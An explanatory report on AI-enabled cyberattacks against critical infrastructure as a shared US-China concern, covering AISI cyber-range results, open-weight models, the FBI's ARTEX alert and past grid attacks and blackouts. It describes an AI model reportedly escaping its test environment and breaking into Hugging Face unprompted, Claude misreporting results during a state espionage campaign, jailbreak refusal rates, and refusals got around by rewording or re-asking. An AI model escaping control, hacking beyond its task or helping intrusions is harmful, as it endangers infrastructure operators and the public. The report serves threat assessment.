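# AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a shared US-China security concern

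## What is critical infrastructure, and how are its computers attacked?

An AI-enabled cyberattack is a break-in to computers in which artificial intelligence does some of the work, such as finding the flaw that lets the intruder in. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy, such as power, water, payments, hospitals and telecoms. The United States and China both depend on such systems and build the most capable AI models, and each accuses the other of breaking into its networks. The two governments are rivals, but they may face some of the same dangers from criminals or from AI systems that escape their operators' control. It is unclear whether either can deal with those dangers alone.

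### Which sectors each government counts

The concept of critical infrastructure is older than computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces it to American and British military theorists between the two world wars, who speculated that bombing an enemy's industry might bring an easy victory. During the Second World War, Allied planners had trouble working out which plants were critical, and the enemy's economy often withstood the loss of the ones they hit. In the late 1990s, the US government began trying to work out which infrastructure was critical in its own country. Congress adopted the current definition in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

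US officials sort this infrastructure into 16 sectors, listed in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates their protection. In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued regulations in 2021 for what it calls "critical information infrastructure". *Translation* (2021), by Stanford University's DigiChina project, lists eight groups of industries followed by "etc.", so the Chinese list is open-ended. The matches below between the two countries' lists are approximate.

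| US sectors | Nearest match in China's regulations |
|---|---|
| Energy | Energy |
| Communications; information technology | Public telecommunications and information services |
| Water and wastewater | Water |
| Financial services | Finance |
| Transportation systems | Transportation |
| Government services and facilities | E-government |
| Defense industrial base | National defense science, technology and industry |
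| Healthcare and public health; emergency services | Possibly "public services" |
| Chemical; commercial facilities; critical manufacturing; dams; food and agriculture; nuclear reactors, materials and waste | No separate entry |

The Chinese definition also covers systems whose data would cause grave harm if leaked, even if the systems kept working. The US definition is based on the effects of incapacity or destruction. The two governments could therefore agree to the same wording on critical infrastructure but interpret it as covering different systems.

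Chinese officials have called this infrastructure "the central nervous system of economic and social operations" (translated by TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, 2021). China's regulations give priority to energy and telecoms, and require those two sectors to help safeguard the rest. In the United States, telecoms, finance, healthcare and transport also all need electricity, and most would struggle without it unless they had long-term backup power, according to Andrew Faulhaber's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

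Governments also have to decide which plants and networks count as critical. In China, the regulator of each industry writes the criteria, identifies the systems that meet them, and notifies their operators and the public security authorities. In writing the criteria, the regulator must consider how much the industry's core work depends on a system, how much harm its loss would do, and how far the effects would reach into other industries. The US Department of Homeland Security began by asking states for nominations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. Private companies own and operate most US infrastructure, and according to CSIS, federal officials can compel their cooperation only in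 limited cases, such as under specific regulations, contracts or emergency powers.

### Office computers and operational technology

A water company runs two kinds of computer. Office computers handle email, billing and records. The others, called operational technology, control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. One common type is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery on and off with little human involvement.

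Both kinds have vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an intruder can use. A patch is a software change that removes such a flaw. In an office, a central server can send out patches automatically, and people restart their machines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this routine doesn't work at a pumping station. Many industrial processes run continuously, so a restart can halt production or interrupt a service, and operators have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the supplier and the operator need to test a patch thoroughly before installing it, because these machines must respond within tight time limits and a small delay can upset the process. Some systems must then be validated again. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

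Operational technology also usually lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for an office component, according to NIST. Engineers often build it for one specific use, and only one supplier may be able to service it. Some of it is in remote places that are hard to reach. By the time the equipment is retired, the maker of its operating system may have stopped issuing patches. Older controllers may also lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, and may not have the computing power to support them.

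For a long time, isolation made up for much of this. Early control systems used specialized hardware and their own communication protocols, and had little connection to outside networks. Operators have since linked them to office networks and moved to standard internet technology, to save money and let staff work remotely. Those links also give intruders a way in. Many chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities also have a separate safety system, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. Designers traditionally kept this system physically apart from the main controls, so that reaching one did not give an intruder access to the other. Some modern designs, however, let the two communicate.

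According to NIST, every kind of critical infrastructure uses operational technology, but attackers can sometimes do damage without reaching it. A failure of ordinary office computers can stop a bank from making payments or cause a hospital to lose its patient records.

### The steps of an intrusion

Security specialists usually describe an intrusion as a chain of steps. The best-known version is the "cyber kill chain", which the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed in 2011, according to the University of Tulsa's *Understanding the Stages of the Cyber Kill Chain*. EC-Council's *The Cyber Kill Chain* (2022), an introduction by a company that trains security staff, lists seven stages, while *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, by the Scottish local authority Highland Council, lists four. Both describe the same basic sequence, which this section explains in plain terms.

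An intruder starts by studying the target from outside to learn what software it runs, who works there, and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. The intruder is looking for a vulnerability, which may be one that the software's maker has announced but the target has not yet patched, or one that nobody else has noticed.

An intruder who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or cause damage. For some flaws, no one ever finds an exploit, and for others it takes long trial and error. For most of the history of computing, this work has required specialists, who are scarce.

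The intruder uses the exploit to get into a first machine. They can also skip the technical work at this step, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password, which is why advice to organizations focuses so much on training staff.

The first machine an intruder breaks into is rarely the one they want, and might belong to someone in the accounts department. From there the intruder moves to other machines, collecting passwords and permissions, and in an infrastructure company may look for the link between the office network and the operational technology. Some intruders use the administrative tools already on the machines, which CISA and others call "living off the land". This leaves little foreign software for defenders to find. Highland Council warns that an intruder with full access is much harder to detect and remove. Patching at this stage closes the original vulnerability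 but does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

At the end of the chain, the intruder steals something, waits, or disrupts the system. Defenders can stop an attack by breaking the chain at any earlier point, and the model is useful to them mostly because it shows where those points are.

### Espionage, pre-positioning and disruption

An intrusion can end in espionage, pre-positioning or a disruptive attack. Espionage is the theft of information, such as contracts, designs, messages or personal records. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime so that it can be disrupted later. A disruptive attack makes the system stop or misbehave, for example by wiping its data or opening a circuit breaker.

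Spying and sabotage look much the same until the last step. Suppose the security staff of a power company find that an intruder in the office network has copied a diagram of the control system. A spy might want the diagram for its own sake, a saboteur would need it for planning, and an intruder who came for one purpose could later switch to the other. Defenders therefore have to infer intent from circumstances, above all from whether the target holds secrets worth stealing. US agencies reasoned this way about Volt Typhoon, a group of intruders that they link to the Chinese state. CISA and its partners judged "with high confidence" that the group's choice of targets pointed to pre-positioning for a later attack. Such an inference can be strong, but because it is about intentions, the accused government can always deny it.

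States treat the three acts differently. Governments have long spied on one another and mostly tolerate it, whereas cutting off a city's water could bring a military response. Pre-positioning falls between the two because it does no immediate harm, but its only purpose is to make later harm possible.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers set by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a text window for typing instructions to a computer). Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about vulnerabilities, an agent can try something, read the error message, and try something else, for hours if necessary. An intrusion consists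 largely of such work.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse customers, watch for misuse, or decide not to release the model. According to CSIS, the US developer Anthropic announced in 2026 that it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Developers lose these controls when they release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once copies are in circulation, neither the developer nor a government can withdraw access.

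"Superhuman" means better than the best human specialists at a specific task. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. An AI system could be superhuman at finding flaws in software and still be mediocre at many other tasks, and that one skill may be enough to affect the safety of a power grid.

"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in virtually every field. But at the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which is the one US law already gives for artificial intelligence. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, which would include spam filters.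 The president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The wording is also used in diplomacy. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary, which calls it a channel "for SI incidents". That phrase does not restrict the channel to machines that outthink people, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the agreement as covering AI-related incidents.

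### Four possible sources of an attack

A rival state is the obvious suspect, because its military or intelligence services have the money and patience to prepare for years. The attacker could also be a non-state actor, meaning a criminal group, terrorist group or individual not acting for a government. Criminals mostly want money, and may lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom to release them. Faulhaber expects AI to enable terrorist groups and lone individuals, as well as states, to carry out large attacks. How far that forecast has come true depends on what AI models can now do.

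An AI agent could also attack without being told to. While carrying out a legitimate task, it might break into a system because doing so helps complete the task. The agent's operator may have been negligent, but nobody decided to attack. Finally, a country can be harmed by an attack on someone else that spreads. The same software runs in Shanghai and Chicago, so malicious code that copies itself from machine to machine can spread beyond the network its author targeted.

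In the control room, these may be impossible to tell apart for at least the first few hours. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders, can take far longer than a government under pressure is willing to wait. If a blackout hits the United States or China during a crisis over Taiwan, officials there will suspect the other government first, whoever is responsible. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for a step, such as a notification or an exchange of contacts, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces.

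## How well can AI systems attack computer networks today?

The best AI models of December 2026 can break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help, typically in less than two days and for a few hundred dollars. Criminals and states also use AI agents against real organizations, including some in finance and energy. There is much less evidence that an AI agent could cause a chosen physical effect, such as opening a particular set of circuit breakers.

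### Simulated attacks

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are short tasks that each require one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Others are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. Attacking a range is closer to a real intrusion, because the model must plan ahead, use what it learned many steps earlier and recover from its mistakes.

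AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers planted vulnerabilities for it to find. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

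Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, or roughly 75 million words. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When limited to 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two of the attack's 32 steps on average. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed almost ten under the same limit. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack.

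AISI tests AI models' ability to attack industrial control systems with Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck among the office computers and never reached the operational technology. A later version completed the attack in some attempts, again with no defenders present.

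These were easy targets, so AISI built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. The model is told to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines and has to work out everything else.

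The table below compares the three ranges. The figures for the first two come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Those for Zero Energy come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The EconoTimes article reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

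| Range | Target | Completed attempts | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network, 32 steps | Mythos Preview (later version) 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | None active |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | Mythos Preview (later version) 3 of 10 | None active |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none | Automatic protection, no security staff |

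The two Astra models got through Zero Energy partly by doing research. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It described the work as "original and experimental security research" (CNA, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

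Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. It also turned off a built-in Windows protection that ran badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Probably the most important omission was a security team. The machines ran protective software, but no person or AI system was there to investigate alerts and remove the intruder, and 15 hours would have been plenty of time to do so.

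### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable from year to year, so the results understate what the newer models can do.

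In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend.

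The exact doubling time is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those. It also relies on experts' guesses about how long most of the shorter tasks would take. But leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models write software, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

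A bigger problem is that the test is now too easy for the models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the long tasks every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The ranges are therefore the better guide to progress since the spring. In April 2026 the best model could sometimes get through a weakly defended network full of planted flaws, and by December two models could reliably get through a hardened one.

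### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on real software as well as simulations in spring 2026. When testers told it to, the model found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists. The model also completed 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

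Anyone with access to such a model could look for unknown flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies run. CSIS reported that Anthropic therefore withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first. This could only give defenders more time, because other developers were close behind. In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

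OpenAI has since publicly released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. It is the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and has found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself, according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI relies on safeguards rather than withholding the model. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI also monitors accounts and makes the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk.

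Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets. The model scored 100% on tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also tested it against "fully hardened targets", but its attacks failed. This is compatible with the Zero Energy results, because AISI's hardened network lacked some protections.

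There is less public evidence on Google's models. AISI's first Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and the institute said it expected to test other companies' models later.

The choice of model may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. Booz Allen, a consultancy that does a lot of work for the US government, had 18 American and Chinese models try to break into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed the attack. But the gap closed when the testers added a cheap harness, which is software that gives a model tools, instructions and a way to keep track of its work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm sells cyber services and wants the government to spend more on them, so its warnings deserve some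 caution. But AISI also says that its own simple harness limits what models can do. A government that restricts only the strongest models would miss weaker ones that a good harness makes dangerous.

### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. That lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before a given level of hacking ability becomes available to everyone, without safeguards.

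AISI put that lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The strongest open-weight model it had tested by then was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also Chinese, trailed by about five months on the short tasks and did worse on The Last Ones. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence of the gap's size because it has fewer of them, but they may be a better guide to real attacks, which require an agent to keep going for many steps.

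Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

Later in 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One test measured how far a model could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder, and it complied with requests to help with attacks.

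Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defenses. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. That is a lag of about four or five months, which AISI thinks has broadly held.

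Freely available models follow the fast-moving frontier at a steady lag, so they are also getting much better. If the lag stays the same, someone will probably publish an open-weight model in the first half of 2027 that can solve Zero Energy. AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open-weight developers will match any particular jump. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and once their weights are public, a criminal can use them against a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York.

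### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. They had presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

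Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It studied the targets, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at a few points in each operation, for instance to approve moving from studying a target to breaking in. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

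These figures come from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but knew less about what its members did elsewhere. The estimate of 80% to 90% also measures the amount of work Claude did, and a human decision about whom to attack may matter more than thousands of automated steps. Still, the campaign showed that hackers could use a commercial model from 2025 to do most of the work of an intrusion, and that model was much weaker than those available a year later.

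Booz Allen mentions two later cases. In July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face, although nobody had told it to. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI tools against several government organizations in an Asian country.

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

The espionage group had to trick a closed model into helping, but attackers no longer need to. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated November 13, describes ARTEX, a free tool that turns an ordinary AI model into a team of hacking agents. The user states a goal in everyday language, and the agents carry out most of the intrusion. ARTEX is a harness, meaning that it has no model of its own and runs on an existing one, such as Claude, GPT or one of several Chinese models.

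A developer whom news reports identify as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer published ARTEX in the summer of 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organization has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The FBI says "a variety of malicious cyber actors" have used it since at least August against targets in finance, energy, healthcare, telecoms, government and other sectors. Greig (2026) writes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the users include both criminals and states. The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and took the code down in October, but other people had already copied it. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and the FBI thinks the real number of installations is much higher.

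In one case the FBI describes, financially motivated attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. This partly supports Faulhaber's forecast that AI would enable lone individuals to carry out large attacks, although stealing data falls far short of causing a blackout.

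Most of the attackers whose installations researchers could examine were using Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says attackers use these models because they are capable and fairly cheap, and don't visibly refuse when a user describes the work as penetration testing. Attackers who could have chosen a stronger model therefore often preferred one that was good enough and would comply, which makes it less reassuring that open-weight models lag behind the strongest ones.

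On December 5 the FBI widened its warning, calling ARTEX one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Neither agency has said who was behind the attacks, and CISA's "numerous" is hard to interpret without a count.

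### Superhuman speed, uncertain physical effects

AI agents can already work faster and at a larger scale than any human. They can send several requests a second for hours, change a failed request immediately, and try a newly found password wherever it might work. One person can run agents against many networks at the same time. Because a human response may come too late, the FBI now advises organizations to have their systems cancel stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, and to have staff review those actions afterward.

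The best models are probably also superhuman at finding flaws. The zero-days are stronger evidence of this than perfect test scores, because people have been searching browsers and operating systems for flaws for decades. Perfect scores are weak evidence because they mostly mean that the test is too easy to separate a model from the best specialists. The same skill may extend to the mathematics that protects data. Skinner reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare has warned that AI could threaten current encryption standards.

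Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 52% of its tasks in evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though the newer model was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, and in some of the attacks that the FBI studied, protective software blocked the agents' attempts to reach the machines that control a Windows network. An intruder who wants to steal data in three hours can tolerate some suspicious activity, but pre-positioning requires staying hidden for months or years, and there is little public evidence that an AI agent can do that on its own.

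Simulated tests leave out some things that would help an attacker and some that would hinder one. Zero Energy has no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems, which are common ways into a real company. It also has no cloud services, which most organizations now depend on to verify logins and for much of their security. AISI did not measure what a skilled person could do with the models' help, and it thinks human guidance, a larger budget or a better harness could improve the results.

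The public evidence on AI attacks against operational technology comes from a handful of simulations. Mythos Preview's three successes on Cooling Tower show that a model can complete a short attack on an undefended control system. Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* describes a contest in which the company's AI system completed 32 of 34 challenges in simulated industrial environments. The system led for part of the eighth hour and finished in the top ten. But this is a vendor's account of its own product, and contest challenges have known solutions.

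Neither result shows that an AI agent could cause a chosen effect in a real plant. The attacker would have to understand the physical process as well as the computers, and the equipment is often custom-built for the site. An agent on an office network can fail and try again, but in a plant a wrong command might trigger the safety system or alert the operators, and the attacker usually has no copy of the plant to practice on. Future models may well overcome these obstacles, since AI is improving quickly at everything else an intrusion requires.

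## How could a cyberattack on power, finance or water become a national emergency?

An attacker may be able to cause a national emergency without precise control of a power plant, because a local failure in a grid or payment network can spread far beyond where it began. Failures can also spread between sectors, as when a blackout stops the pumps at a waterworks. A flaw in widely used software can let an attacker hit many organizations at once. So far, cyberattacks on infrastructure have mostly caused short, local outages, but AI weakens some of the reasons for that more than others.

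### How a blackout spreads

Grid operators must match supply to demand from second to second. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that power stations must generate electricity as people use it because storing large quantities is expensive. Batteries have become much cheaper since then but still hold only a small part of what a large grid uses in a day.

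The current in North American grids runs at 60 cycles a second, and in China's at 50. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and this frequency drops. A large change in frequency can make turbines vibrate and damage their blades. Automatic equipment therefore cuts off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. If that isn't enough, generators shut down to avoid damage, and each shutdown makes the shortage worse.

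Operators also have little control over the route electricity takes. It divides among all the available lines, so when one line fails, the others immediately carry its share. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and may short-circuit by touching a tree. Protective relays disconnect a line when they detect dangerous conditions, which saves the line but shifts its load to others. During a severe disturbance, common types of relay cannot distinguish an overload from a short circuit, so they may disconnect lines that have nothing wrong with them.

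On August 14, 2003, local failures in Ohio grew into a blackout across parts of the United States and Canada. The alarm system in a utility's control room stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. In the hour after 3:05 p.m., a series of power lines failed, partly because the utility had let trees grow too close to them. Just before 4:06 p.m., another major line failed and started a cascade, which the task force that investigated the blackout says people cannot stop once it has begun. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and about 50 million people had lost power. The cascade died out where the lines were dense enough, or far enough from Ohio, to absorb the power swings. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

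Spain and Portugal had even less time on April 28, 2025. The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57 p.m., and by 12:33:21 the two countries had lost their main connections to France and Morocco, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. This time, voltage rose too high. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further. Automatically disconnecting customers could not stop the collapse, because that safeguard was designed for a shortage of power. Spain had equipment for lowering the voltage, but staff had to switch it on by hand and didn't have time to connect all of it.

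Both blackouts were accidents. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the Iberian one to many interacting factors, with no single root cause. An attacker would find it hard to reproduce such a combination, but might not need to. Operators run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one major line or generator, which engineers call the "N minus 1" rule. This works well against random failures, which rarely coincide, but gives less protection against an attacker who can disable several of them at once. The attacker would still need to know which losses the grid could not absorb, which changes with the weather and the time of day.

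### Why a restart is slow

Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate their own. A few can start without it, which engineers call a black start. Operators use these stations to power small separate areas, add customers gradually to keep supply and demand matched, and then join the areas together.

After the Iberian blackout, the first attempts at a black start failed and some lines disconnected repeatedly, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 4 a.m. After the 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

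These operators were restarting grids that were mostly undamaged, with control computers they could trust. An attacker who had also wiped those computers would slow them down. Destroying equipment would delay them even longer, because manufacturers build large transformers to order and can take a year or more to deliver one. How long a blackout lasts therefore depends mostly on whether the attack has destroyed equipment that is hard to replace.

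### Attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish grids

The first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by hackers occurred in Ukraine on December 23, 2015. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's information-sharing center, and SANS, a security training organization, describes coordinated attacks on three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They used the companies' control software to open circuit breakers, then wiped computers and disabled communication equipment to delay repairs.

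The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut power to about 225,000 customers. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that crews restored power within six hours by switching to manual operation. The power companies then worked without much of their automation for almost a year. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on the national power system as "low" because the outage was short and reached a very small share of Ukraine's consumers.

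A year later, an attack centered on a single high-voltage transmission substation cut power to part of Kyiv, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017). The outage lasted just over an hour and cut the city's electricity consumption by about a fifth, according to *Industroyer*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense research center. The attackers had apparently automated the work. Lee and Conway estimate that software did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015.

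The 2016 attackers may have wanted to do much more than cut power for an hour. Dragos, the industrial security company that Lee runs, found that they also tried and failed to disable protective relays at the substation. Dragos thinks the blackout was meant as the first step of a more ambitious attack on the grid's protection. The failed attempt matters more than the blackout because a grid without working relays can damage its own equipment when operators are hurrying to restore it.

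Attackers tried again at more sites in Poland on December 29, 2025, during a cold spell. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, they targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms shared weaknesses, including unchanged factory passwords. The attackers disabled controllers at the farms, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely. But the farms kept generating, and CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped. At the heating plant, security software blocked an attempt to wipe the computers.

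The attackers did achieve a physical effect at a second, smaller heating plant, where they shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, and the 50,000 residents who depended on the plant still had heat. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed the attack on this plant more than seven months later.

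| Event | Cause | Extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US and Ontario, 2003 | Accident | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the US |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Cyberattack | About a fifth of the city's consumption | Just over an hour |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Accident | Both mainlands | Up to about 15 hours |
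| Poland, 2025 | Cyberattack | No customers lost power or heat | None |

The accidents were far worse than the attacks, partly because the accidents involved cascades and no cyberattack in the table came close to starting one. In 2015 the attackers opened breakers in local distribution networks, which cuts off the customers on those lines but usually does little to the transmission grid. In Poland, attackers hit sites whose combined output the grid could do without.

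### A bank that cannot send payments

Banks settle large payments by moving money between their accounts at the central bank. In the United States, most of these payments go through Fedwire, a system run by the Federal Reserve. Fedwire handled about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it. Banks plan their outgoing payments around the money they expect to receive that day, so a problem at one of the five can quickly spread to the others.

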